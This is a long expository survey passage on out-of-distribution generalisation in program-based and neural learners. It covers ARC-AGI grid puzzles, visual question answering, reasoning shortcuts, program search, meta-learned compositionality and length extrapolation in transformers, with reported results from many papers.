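A test task that is absent from the 14 training tasks can still appear in some form in a model's pretraining data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of contamination, in which the training data contains exact copies of test examples, examples with the same meaning, or other examples from the same source. Ouellette generated new grids, so exact copies are unlikely. But a web page with code for shifting a matrix left has much the same meaning as the shift-left task, even though they look nothing alike.

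Ouellette raises this objection to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, which reported large gains on public ARC-AGI tasks. The model was pretrained, the test tasks were available online, and some of the synthetic training tasks could have overlapped with them. The gains are real, but they do not show that the model can solve tasks with a new structure.

Knowing where a model's knowledge came from helps predict how it will do on new problems, though someone who only wants these puzzles solved may not care. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal or the hidden assumptions change.

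### Questions about photographs

SCAN and the grid puzzles are artificial and free of noise, which suits programs. *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compared the two kinds of learner on questions about real photographs. The purely neural learners were pretrained networks that predict an answer from the images and the question. In the program-based learners, one network lists the objects in each image with their properties and relations, a language model turns the question into a program, and the computer runs the program on the list.

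They tested four kinds of shift. In the first, a question covers several images, such as "How many images have 2 bottles?" Zhu and colleagues asked it about one image at a time, surrounded by unrelated images, then added up the answers. A consistent learner should get the same total. The second changes words in the question, such as the object it asks about. The third combines familiar elements of questions in new ways, and the fourth moves from one benchmark, GQA, to another, VQA. This table gives one example of each:

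| Shift | Purely neural: before → after | Program-based: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Images separated, yes/no questions | 72.1% → 52.5% | 70.9% → 70.8% |
| Different object in the question | 89.1% → 73.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| New combination of counting and attributes | 62.6% → 58.7% | 72.4% → 70.9% |
| GQA to VQA, open questions | 81.8% → 78.7% | 60.1% → 8.3% |

The purely neural learners did worse when the images were separated. They had trained on a mix of relevant and irrelevant images. When one network was given more irrelevant images than usual, it answered "no" to 93% of the yes/no questions, apparently because it had learned to associate irrelevant images with that answer.

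Changes of wording affected the two kinds of learner differently. When "at least" became "less than", which reverses the answer, one purely neural network's score fell from 87.6% to 21.1% because it mostly kept giving the old answer. A program-based learner's score fell from 75.1% to 52.3%. But when "at least" became "no less than", which means the same thing, the program-based learner's score on counting questions fell from 48.9% to 23.7% because its language model had trouble translating the unfamiliar phrase into a program. The neural network's score stayed at about 54%. When Zhu and colleagues added at most five examples of the new wording to the training data, the program-based learner improved quickly and the neural network more slowly.

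Program-based learners did better on most of the new combinations, but only because Zhu and colleagues had redesigned the DSL. In the original DSL, choosing between two names was a single operation, "choose_name", which the language model could not learn if no training question used it. Zhu and colleagues split it into "choose" and "name", each of which occurred in other training questions, and made similar changes that reduced the DSL from 33 operations to 17. On three types of question absent from training, the learners scored 0% with the original DSL and 46%, 45% and 25% with the new one.

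The purely neural network scored 2%, 71% and 0% on the same three question types. It scored higher than the program-based learner on the second type, questions about whether several objects share an attribute, probably because their wording resembled that of another question type in its training data. The programs for that type and the second type were quite different, so the similar wording did not help the program-based learner.

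The fall to 8.3% on VQA had little to do with combining operations. Zhu and colleagues inspected 40 examples by hand. They judged more than three-quarters of the programs correct, and fewer than a tenth needed a new primitive. But about 80% of the programs for open questions stopped with an error because they searched for an object that the image network had not listed. A program might search for a "mattress" where the image network had listed a "bed". The purely neural network could still answer because it doesn't match names against a list.

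### New words for known concepts

*NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) addresses the problem of words that were absent from training. Like other program-based systems for questions about images, it uses a language model to turn "the blue square" into a program that checks each object for "blue" and "square". In LEFT, an earlier system, each of these words has its own small network, so a new word has no trained network. NeSyCoCo instead uses one network for all words, which takes the object's visual features and the word's embedding, a list of numbers learned from text so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The network can therefore handle a new word if its embedding is close to that of a word from training.

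In one test, Kamali and colleagues took questions about pictures of simple solids and replaced words in the programs with near-synonyms, such as "huge" for "large". NeSyCoCo scored 99.7% with the original words. With one word changed, it scored 92.1% and LEFT scored 81.9%. With every word on the list replaced, NeSyCoCo outscored LEFT by 73.4% to 49.5%, but still lost about a quarter of its original accuracy.

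The loss came from particular words. NeSyCoCo's scores for "huge" and "large" had a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.20 for "chocolate" and "brown" and about zero for "ball" and "sphere". People use the words in the last two pairs in different contexts, so their embeddings are less alike than their meanings in this test. The test changed the programs directly, so it did not measure whether the language model could translate a reworded question.

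On ReaSCAN, which tests new combinations of descriptions in a grid world, NeSyCoCo found the right object 97.5% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for a purely neural transformer. Most of this difference comes from one of the seven tests, in which some clauses begin with "that is" instead of "and". NeSyCoCo scored 95.9% on that test and the transformer scored 21.7%. Their averages on the other six tests were 97.7% and 95.8%.

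How a program combines its networks' scores also affected accuracy. To find something both red and rubber, LEFT takes the lower of the scores from its "red" and "rubber" networks. But the networks use different scales, so a low number for "red" can outweigh the evidence for "rubber". NeSyCoCo puts every score between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. This and related changes to the other logical operations raised average accuracy on ReaSCAN from 92.5% to 96.5%, and word embeddings added one more point.

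Using a program helped much less on CLEVR-CoGenT, the test that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders. MDETR, a purely neural system, fell from 99.7% to 76.2%, and LEFT fell from 99.5% to the same 76.2%. NeSyCoCo did slightly better, falling from 99.6% to 78.8%. The program for "red cube" correctly checks for "red" and "cube" separately, but the network that recognises cubes was not trained on red ones, so it may have learned to use colour as evidence of shape. If so, the error occurs within the "cube" check itself, and rearranging the program cannot correct it.

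## When do program-based learners fail to generalise?

A program-based learner can fail because it misreads a picture, as may have happened with the red cubes. It can also fail because its language lacks the operations a concept needs, the examples fit more than one rule, the search misses the right program, or the concept has no definite rule.

### Concepts the language cannot express

Ouellette also tested GridCoder2, the program search from the grid-puzzle comparison, on the training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, after enlarging the DSL from 34 primitives to 45 and adding six tasks to the training data. The enlarged DSL could express at most 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. GridCoder2 solved 15 of these, or 83%, but that was only 1.5% of the whole set.

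Even a perfect search would have raised the total to only 1.8%. Ouellette attributes the low coverage largely to the lack of any operation for detecting and moving objects. In many ARC-AGI puzzles, a patch of coloured cells moves or changes as a unit. A program built from instructions for single cells would first have to work out which cells belong together, and GridCoder2's search goes no deeper than 20 instructions.

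The designer can add primitives, but this enlarges the search space. Doubling the number of primitives multiplies the number of possible six-step sequences by 64.

Another option is to let the learner extend its own vocabulary. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, by Sha, Shindo and colleagues, does this with NeSy-π, a system that learns rules for classifying scenes of objects on a table. NeSy-π starts with hand-written predicates (tests that are true or false of objects) for shape, colour, distance, direction and slope. It builds rules one condition at a time, keeps the best, and joins several of them with "or" to make a new predicate. For example, joining "both objects are red" and "both objects are blue" gives a predicate for "same colour".

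The score multiplies a rule's average confidence on scenes that show the pattern by its average confidence in rejecting scenes that don't. For the pattern "three objects of the same colour and shape", the score rose from 0.34 without invented predicates to 0.92 with them. For squares made of objects, it rose from 0.36 to 0.83. On 26 letter shapes, the average rose only from 0.86 to 0.91, but learning took about half as long.

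These invented predicates are lists of cases, so they extrapolate poorly. A "same colour" predicate made from red pairs and blue pairs would reject two green objects. NeSy-π's rule for "close" lists five neighbouring distance bands and would reject a pair at any other distance, even a shorter one.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) let the learner find the rules. A network turns each image into a few true-or-false symbols, and a logical formula connects the symbols to the answer. At first the formula allows every combination of symbols and answers. The learner then repeatedly removes combinations that the training data hardly support and retrains the network to fit the remaining formula.

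They tested this on adding two handwritten numbers. The learners trained on three-digit numbers and then had to add longer ones. The table shows the share of sums with every digit right for the learned rules and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a DNC (which has an additional memory).

| Digits per number | LSTM | DNC | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.6% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 74.8% | 82.9% |
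| 20 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 68.6% |

The learned rules seem to get worse as the numbers grow, but longer numbers also contain more digits to misread. Two 20-digit numbers take 40 images. If a single misread digit spoils the sum and errors are independent, a score of 68.6% means that the learner handled about 99.06% of images correctly. The same rate predicts the scores on shorter numbers almost exactly:

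$$0.9906^{10} \approx 0.91 \qquad 0.9906^{20} \approx 0.83 \qquad 0.9906^{40} \approx 0.69$$

So the addition rule worked at every length. The same calculation gives the DNC a steady rate of about 98.6%, so it did not get worse with length either. It did worse at 20 digits because its rate per image was about half a percentage point lower. Both learners probably extrapolated because of the one thing Liu and colleagues built into all the learners, a recursive procedure that processes the ones digits, then the tens, and so on.

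The learners differed more clearly on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. After training on towers of five disks, the learned rules predicted 86.1% of move sequences correctly with seven or nine disks, compared with 79.3% for the LSTM and 66.7% for the DNC. A system given the correct rules scored 89.0%, so having to learn them lowered accuracy only slightly, although the learner had some help from earlier practice at comparing the sizes of two disks.

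### Several rules that fit

A sequence begins 1, 2, 4. If each number is double the last, the next is 8. But the formula $(n^2+n+2)/2$, with $n$ starting at 0, also gives 1, 2 and 4, and its next value is 7. It is a natural rule, since it gives the largest number of pieces you can cut a pancake into with $n$ straight cuts.

If the fourth number is 8, the pancake formula is wrong, but $(n^3+5n+6)/6$ fits all four numbers and gives 15 next, where doubling gives 16. However many numbers the learner sees, some polynomial fits them all and gives a different next number from doubling. These polynomials get longer as the learner sees more numbers, though, so a learner that prefers short programs is less likely to choose them.

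That preference does harm when the wrong program is shorter. For example, GridCoder2 produced a program that shifts the contents to the right but never empties the leftmost column. In a puzzle that shifts the contents up and to the right, it also left out the step that empties the bottom row. A search that tries more probable programs first and stops at the first one that fits is likely to find such shortened programs, because every extra instruction lowers a program's probability.

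More examples help only if they vary in the right way. Suppose the leftmost column is empty in 30% of grids. The shortened program then fits one random example 30% of the time and three random examples 2.7% of the time. But if the column is empty in all the examples, the shortened program fits them all, however many there are. A more direct remedy is to run all the programs that fit the examples on further inputs, find an input where their outputs differ, and ask a person for the right answer.

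How someone chose the examples can also be informative. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (Zhou, Feinman and Lake, 2024) presents a program-based model of how people learn invented figures made of a few joined shapes. Suppose three examples show the same figure the same way up. They fit both "this figure, this way up" and "this figure in any of four orientations". If the examples are random members of the concept, the broad version would produce three in this orientation only once in $4^3 = 64$ tries, so the examples favour the narrow version by 64 to 1.

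People often chose the broad version anyway. To match their judgments, the model needed a prior probability of 0.999 that orientation doesn't matter. This prior suits most everyday objects, but it would mislead a learner about a concept such as "upright".

### Right answers from wrong symbols

In many hybrid systems, developers train the network that turns images into symbols only on the program's final answers, because labelling every symbol is expensive. The network can then learn the wrong symbols and still get every answer right. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but whose symbols differ from the true ones.

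Their example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the car stop at all the right times. But if an ambulance reused the network with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it would drive on during emergencies even when there are people in the road.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true situation, $\alpha(g)$ the symbols that the network outputs for it, and $\beta$ the program that turns symbols into an answer. A mapping $\alpha$ fits the training data perfectly if

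$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every situation $g$ in training. With only two symbols, "red" and "pedestrian", there are four situations. The network has to map "neither" to itself because only that combination means "go". It can map each of the other three to any of the three combinations that mean "stop", which gives $3^3 = 27$ mappings. One is correct and 26 are shortcuts, even though the training data include every possible situation.

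Each remedy adds a condition on the mapping. In this small example, the conditions that Marconato and colleagues derive leave the following numbers:

| Additional training | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Reconstruct the scene from the symbols, so that different situations need different symbols | 6 |
| Learn the ambulance's emergency rule as well | 4 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| Label the symbols in all four situations | 1 |

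Only full labelling removes every shortcut here, and developers wanted to avoid that expense. Marconato and colleagues found no remedy that works widely. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and labelling.

Shortcuts matter for extrapolation because a new combination can expose them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and gives an addition problem in which a network can swap the digits 1 and 2 without breaking any rule. This could happen if 1 and 2 always appeared together in training, because 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are equal. If the learner then had to add 1 and 1, it would read each 1 as a 2 and answer 4.

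The program can also be imperfect, so that only a wrong symbol leads to the right answer. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "symbol hallucination" for both this case and reasoning shortcuts. One of its tests is to identify plants from pictures of leaves. The program is a decision tree, based on a forestry database, that uses a leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one leaf, the trained network predicted a "serrulate" (finely toothed) edge, and the program gave the right species. Gemini, a general-purpose model not trained on this task, predicted an "entire" (smooth) edge, and the program gave the wrong species. It is hard to tell from the picture which edge the leaf has.

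Stein and colleagues then showed people leaves that the trained system had classified correctly and the Gemini version had not. The majority rejected the trained network's description of the edge in 59% of cases and of the shape in 60%. People barely agreed with one another about texture. In two other tests, on family relationships and pictures of simple solids, the trained system had the right symbols in 0% and 14% of the cases where it was right and the Gemini version was wrong. All these figures cover only such cases, so the trained system's symbols may be much better overall.

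Their remedy is to recognise the symbols with a large pretrained model that isn't trained through the program, so it cannot learn symbols that merely suit the program. The best systems of this kind beat those trained through the program by 39 percentage points on family relationships and 15 on pictures of solids, but trailed them by 31 on leaves. They were also less sensitive to noise. On handwritten arithmetic, slight image noise lowered the score of the system trained through the program by 21 points and that of the pretrained one by 6.

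Newer models than the ones tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, may do better. But if a photograph doesn't show whether a leaf's edge is toothed, better recognition won't help.

### Programs the search never reaches

A neural network that guides a search can steer it away from the right program if that program is unlike those in the network's training data.

Suppose a program has six steps and the network gives each correct step a probability of one half. A random attempt then has a 1 in 64 chance of finding the program. If one step is unfamiliar and gets a probability of only 2%, the chance falls to 1 in 1,600. GridCoder2 ignores any instruction to which its transformer assigns a probability of 1% or less, so its ordinary search can never find a program that needs one. If the search runs out of options before the time limit, it restarts with extra probability on randomly chosen parts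 of the first instruction. This fallback solved three more puzzle instances.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) measured how well such networks handle unfamiliar programs, using a language small enough to list every program. Each program is a formula in one variable, $x$. The grammar allows $x$ itself, two formulas joined by +, −, × or ÷, and the sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm or square root of a formula. Limiting formulas to six operations gives about seven million usable programs. A transformer receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a formula that reproduces them all.

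Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between programs in two ways:

- **Behaviour:** They ran each program on the same inputs, rescaled the outputs to a common mean and spread, and compressed the results to 32 numbers. The rescaling keeps only the shape of the curve, so $x$ and $x + x$ count as identical.
- **Structure:** They broke each formula's tree of operations into small overlapping pieces and compressed the counts of these pieces to 32 numbers.

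Two programs can be close in syntax but far apart in output, or the reverse. The expressions $x \times x - x$ and $x \times (x - x \div x)$ have different trees but the same outputs, except at zero, where the second is undefined. The formulas $x \times \sin(x)$ and $x \times \exp(x)$ differ by one operation but produce very different curves.

In each space, Voigt and colleagues trained transformers on programs from the central 80% and tested them on new programs from both the centre and the outer 20%. The table shows how often the first attempt was right.

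| What is unfamiliar in the outer region | Centre | Outer region | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | About 0% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% | 30% |

The transformers could fit unfamiliar curves with familiar kinds of formula, but did worse when they had to write unfamiliar kinds of formula. A network that writes programs therefore still has difficulty with new structures, but now when the program itself needs one.

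Repeated attempts make up for much of this. Within ten attempts, the transformers found 30.5% of the programs with unfamiliar structures, more than they found on the first attempt when the structures were familiar. A system can identify the right attempt by running all ten on the 1,000 pairs and keeping the one that fits. Voigt and colleagues did not test a full search or a model that reasons step by step before answering.

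More varied training data also made the transformers more robust. A transformer trained on a million programs that covered behaviours as evenly as possible solved 30.5% of test problems chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen for varied structure or for variety in both structure and behaviour. A transformer trained for variety in both solved about 19% of each of the three kinds, so its lowest score was higher but its best score was much lower. The improvement is smaller when compared with a transformer trained for varied structure alone, which solved 13% to 16% of the problems chosen in the other two ways.

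On out-of-distribution tests, the problems the transformers solved were closer, on average, to a training program than the problems they failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the networks largely interpolate between programs they remember rather than compose new ones from first principles. The pattern fits that explanation, but programs far from the training data may also be inherently harder.

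Larger transformers did better, but the gains were log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of percentage points. If each increase added three points, for example, going from 13% to 19% would take a hundred times the computation. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew. Voigt and colleagues infer that scale alone is not enough and that networks need to be combined with search. But their largest model had only eight layers, and no percentage can keep rising at a constant rate forever, so the trend is weak evidence about today's largest models.

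Breaking an unfamiliar program into steps can help a network write it, because the steps may resemble code the network has seen in training. In *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023), one network predicts what the next piece of code should produce, and another writes code to produce it. The computer runs that code, and the process starts again from the result. For example, to turn the list [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25], the first network might predict [25, 9, 16]. The second network then only has to write code that squares each number, leaving the sorting for the next step.

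Shi and colleagues tested five kinds of shift:

- programs with more steps than any in training
- combinations of operations from groups that training kept apart
- groups of operations in a new order
- an operation inside a longer program when training showed it only on its own, as with "jump" in SCAN
- a use of an operation that training left out but that similar operations suggest

Across these tests, ExeDec was two to four times as accurate as a transformer that wrote the whole program at once. On in-distribution problems, it was only slightly better. A version of ExeDec that worked step by step without predicting intermediate results also did far better than the transformer, though not as well as the full version. Much of the gain therefore comes from writing and running one piece of code at a time, as GridCoder2 does.

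Pretraining on large amounts of code does not by itself solve the problem. Shi and colleagues found that a language model also did significantly worse when the test required new combinations, and that step-by-step prompting helped. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) tested pretrained models on lists, strings and an uncommon graphics language. The models were poor at inferring programs from examples, but fine-tuning made them much better, provided the test problems resembled the fine-tuning data. These models are now old, but the findings match those of Voigt and colleagues, whose training data were fully known.

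### Concepts without a crisp rule

Most programs in this field give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a structure is a tower. People's concepts often also include a sense of which new examples would be good ones. Zhou and colleagues studied both aspects with their invented figures, asking some people to sort new figures and others to build their own.

The program-based model predicted the sorting well, with an average correlation of 0.90 between its predictions and people's judgments. A model that compared the figures using a pretrained image network, without further training on them, reached 0.58. Removing variables from the program-based model lowered its correlation to 0.84, mainly because it could no longer express rules such as "two copies of the same part".

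When people built figures, they tended to complete patterns in the examples, which the program-based model failed to capture. If three examples showed a figure in three of its four orientations, people tended to build the fourth. If the examples doubled three of the four available parts, people tended to double the remaining one. In trials with an incomplete pattern like these, 59% of the figures people built completed it. The model treats examples as independent draws from the concept, so it gives the missing orientation no more probability than the other three.

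Zhou and colleagues then built a hybrid of a program and neural networks. The program repeatedly adds a part, attaches it and checks whether to stop. The networks use the examples and the unfinished figure to choose each part, where to attach it and when to stop. On figures from held-out trials, the hybrid's average log-likelihood was −4.444, compared with −4.741 for the program-based model. If these are natural logarithms, the hybrid gave a typical human figure about 35% more probability.

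Zhou and colleagues had only 155 human trials, far fewer than the networks needed, so they also trained the hybrid on figures generated by the program-based model and on artificial examples of the pattern-completing habit. Without the artificial examples, about two-thirds of the improvement remained. When they trained the hybrid only on random concepts from the program-based model, it did worse than that model, probably because few of those concepts resembled the ones in the experiment.

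Better scores here mean a closer match to what people do. The fourth orientation follows the rule no better than the other three. Zhou and colleagues also accept that a programmer could write a special rule for each habit, but they expect the work to be endless. Whether programs are enough therefore depends on the purpose. A robot building a tower of seven needs only the rule, while a system that suggests the example a person would choose also needs the habits.

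### Signs of failure and remedies

The same low score can have any of these causes, but other signs help to tell them apart.

| What has to hold | Sign of failure | Remedies and their costs |
|---|---|---|
| The language can express the concept briefly | No program fits the examples, or only very long ones do | Add primitives or let the learner invent them, which gives the search more to try |
| The examples rule out other rules | Several short programs fit but give different outputs on new inputs | Ask a person about an input where the outputs differ, or collect more varied examples |
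| The networks supply the right symbols | Final answers are right, but people reject the symbols or the symbols fail in another task | Label some symbols, train on several tasks, or use a pretrained model for recognition; none of these is sure to work |
| The search reaches the program | The search finds nothing although a suitable program exists, or extra attempts keep raising the score | Run code after each step, train on more varied programs, or allow more attempts, which takes more computation |
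| The concept has a definite rule | Every short program leaves many exceptions, or people favour some valid examples over others | Let networks make some choices within the program, which requires data about those choices |

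## Can neural networks extrapolate without explicit programs?

Some neural networks extrapolate without writing a program, such as the graph networks that found shortest routes on larger graphs and the transformers that generalized from 30-digit to 60-digit sums. The strongest other results come from networks that practise on thousands of small tasks, or that run the same weights for more steps when a problem is larger. These networks still fail on some problems that a correct program would solve, so researchers disagree about whether the networks have learned rules or only trained on a wider range of cases.

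### Practice at combining words

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that represents the two names and the verb separately can always swap the names, but a neural network will not necessarily be able to.

The SCAN experiments seemed to support this argument, because networks that had learned "jump" could not use it in "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) responded with a training method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which trains a transformer on 100,000 tiny languages instead of one. Words change meaning from one language to the next, so the network can't store the meanings in its weights and has to work them out from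 examples.

Each language has four words for colours and three function words, which repeat or rearrange the output of the words beside them. In one training episode, the network receives 14 study examples from a single language, together with a query. A shortened episode looks like this:

```
dax      →  RED
wif      →  GREEN
lug      →  BLUE
dax fep  →  RED RED RED
wif fep  →  GREEN GREEN GREEN
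lug fep  →  ?
```

Here "fep" means "three times", so the answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE. In another episode, "fep" might swap the words on either side of it. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network could learn a new language only from the study examples.

Twenty-five people and the network then took the same test, in a language held back from training. People answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. The best trained network scored 82.4% when it sampled answers according to their probabilities, and 100% when it always gave the most probable one. On queries that needed longer outputs than any study example, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8% with sampled answers. A transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples scored 0% in all ten attempts.

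The network's overall accuracy closely matches people's partly because it was trained to imitate the human error rate. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a typical human error in about 20% of the training queries. The 100% score is better evidence that the network could combine the words.

Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) trains a transformer on SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words such as "jump", "walk" and "left" between episodes. Accuracy on new combinations with "jump" was 99.78%, compared with 0.73% for the same kind of transformer without MLC. But the MLC model scored 0% on the SCAN test with longer outputs and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS.

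Lake and Baroni concluded that a new episode has to resemble the training episodes, even though its query can differ from its study examples. This would explain why the network could produce longer outputs in the colour language, where it had trained on many similar episodes, but not in SCAN.

Irie and Lake (2024) argue in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that ordinary training never rewards a network for combining old parts in new ways, so a network's failure to do this is weak evidence that it can't learn to. They accept that giving networks practice at such combinations has the same limit as other neural learning, since a network that has practised combining words will probably not generalise to very different problems.

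The method also works on grids. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses episodes in which an object's shape, colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each trigger a different change. For example, the shape might mean "rotate", the colour "move right" and the neighbour "extend to the left". The study examples show these changes singly and in pairs, and the query combines all three. None of the sets of three changes in the test appeared in training.

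A small network trained with MLC solved 78.3% of these queries. A prize-winning language model with over a thousand times as many parameters solved 78.2% with test-time fine-tuning, and three general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 each solved less than 3%. The small network had trained on about 83,000 episodes of exactly this kind, so its score reflects that practice more than any general superiority.

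Mondorf and colleagues also trained networks on other splits of the data, and these scored 86.7% on average. When the study examples left out pairs of changes, the average fell to 21.0%. The networks could usually combine three changes after studying examples that combined two, but rarely after studying only single changes.

### Where the practice runs out

In the training languages, every function word produced between two and eight colours. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested whether Lake and Baroni's network could learn function words that produce fewer or more. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably as the number rose, but not nine times, or even to output it once.

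Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network on languages in which no function word produced exactly four colours. It could not reliably learn "four times", although training had included rules that produced three and five. A program with the instruction "repeat $n$ times" would have no such gap. Wider coverage did not always help either. When they made all the lengths from two to eight equally common in training, the network had trouble generalising at all.

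The network also failed on some queries in the language of the original test. Of 100 randomly generated queries, it answered 51 correctly and 25 incorrectly whichever words stood for which colours. Its answers to the other 24 were right under some assignments of words to colours and wrong under others, though the assignment should make no difference.

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* looks to the benchmark for an explanation. Of the benchmark's 200 validation languages, 178 used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training. The paper's own copy of the network scored 95.2% on these languages. In a separate test, its accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, from 98.4% for two words to 64.5% for eight, the longest in training, and 16.3% for nine.

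Unfamiliar inputs do not as easily explain the network's failure in a second experiment in the paper. This experiment used two function words, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that keeps it. The study examples showed both functions and both ways of combining the two. The queries then required the network to apply "reverse", "keep" and "reverse" in a row. It answered none of them correctly, and about 80% of its wrong answers matched what it would have produced if all three functions had been "reverse". When the researchers asked for the inner expression and the outer step separately, the network got both right in 98.8% of cases.

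Both rules had familiar forms, and the queries were no longer than those in training, so Lake and Baroni's condition does not explain the failure. Nobody has tested people on the same queries. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already reported that the MLC network failed on several compositional examples.

### More steps for larger problems

A neural network can imitate a program's loop by applying the same weights repeatedly, with more passes for larger inputs.

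Breslow (2025), in *Channel-Wise MLPs Improve the Generalization of Recurrent Convolutional Networks*, tested this on grid puzzles. A convolution updates each cell using its current contents and those of its eight neighbours. It applies the same weights to every cell, so the grid can be any size. Breslow's networks repeat one convolution, typically for twice as many passes as the grid's longer side has cells (40 passes for a 20-by-20 grid). Information moves at most one cell per pass, so a fixed number of passes would be too few for it to cross a large enough grid.

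Breslow compared two versions with about 88,000 parameters each. The plain version has only the convolution. The other adds a small multilayer perceptron after each convolution, which processes each cell's list of numbers ("channels") separately and allows more complicated calculations within a cell before information moves on.

The test used 185 tasks from Re-ARC, a program that generates new examples of ARC-AGI puzzles at a chosen difficulty between 0 and 1. Breslow trained a new network for each task on 32,768 examples with difficulties from 0.3 to 0.5, then tested it on difficulties from 0.55 to 0.8. A prediction counted as correct only if every cell was right.

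| Network | Mean, trained range | Mean, harder range | Relative drop | Median, trained range | Median, harder range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution | 54.8% | 31.1% | 43% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| With channel-wise layers | 60.2% | 39.0% | 35% | 92.2% | 14.6% |

The medians fall much further than the means because most networks solved either nearly all of a task's examples or almost none. On the harder examples, both versions scored zero on 38% of the tasks. On seven tasks, both scored 100%, which is clear evidence that a purely neural learner can extrapolate on some grid rules.

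Breslow does not know why the channel-wise layers help. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, mattered more than these layers did. With a different optimiser, the better network's mean score on the harder examples was only 9.0%, although Breslow did not fully tune that optimiser. Each network also learned only one task, from thousands of examples, and Breslow points out that solving ARC-AGI requires learning new tasks from a few examples.

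Tiny recursive models come closer to that goal. Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced them in *Less is More* (2025), which won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize for papers. The model has 7 million parameters and keeps a current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the notes to improve the answer. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 without pretraining on text.

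The repeated improvement contributes less to these scores than the model's name suggests. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public version that runs for four cycles. Its accuracy was 38.3% after the first cycle and 40.5% after the fourth, and further cycles made no difference. Voting produced a larger gain. The model normally solves 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with changed colours or orientations, and submits the most common answer. With only one copy, it scored 29.3% instead of 40%.

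The model also receives an identifier for each puzzle, which it maps to a list of numbers learned in training. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the list may act as a stored program for the puzzle and the rest of the network as an interpreter that runs it. If so, learning a new list should be enough to solve a new puzzle. But *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) found that good results on new puzzles seemed to require retraining the rest of the network too, which suggests that the program and interpreter are not fully separate.

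*ARC Prize 2025* also describes CompressARC, an even smaller network with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle to find the shortest description of it. Program-based learners use the same principle to choose between programs, but CompressARC uses gradient descent on its weights instead of a search over programs. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

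### Transformers and longer inputs

The simplest ways to help a transformer handle longer inputs change its training inputs. With randomised positions, for instance, a 16-item sequence might receive the position numbers 3, 9, 14 and so on, drawn from a range up to 100. Over many sequences, the network trains on every number in the range, so a 60-item input no longer contains unfamiliar positions. The network still has to learn a rule that works with 60 items.

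Writing out intermediate steps gives a neural network a simpler rule to learn. To decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, a transformer can write "even" or "odd" after each character. Each new word then depends only on the previous word and the next character, however long the string is. But the network must still find the next character reliably, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

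*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes a rule for predicting when a transformer will extrapolate to inputs longer than those it was trained on. Under this rule, called the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer tends to extrapolate if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can easily learn to do.

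For example, a short program can copy a sequence of any length if no item occurs twice. It repeatedly searches the original sequence for the last item it wrote, then writes the item that follows. If items repeat, the last one written may occur in several places with different successors, and the program cannot determine which successor to write. Transformers extrapolate when copying sequences without repeats, but have much more difficulty when items repeat. The conjecture also helped the researchers train transformers that extrapolated strongly on addition and on deciding whether a count is even, the first trained from scratch to do so.

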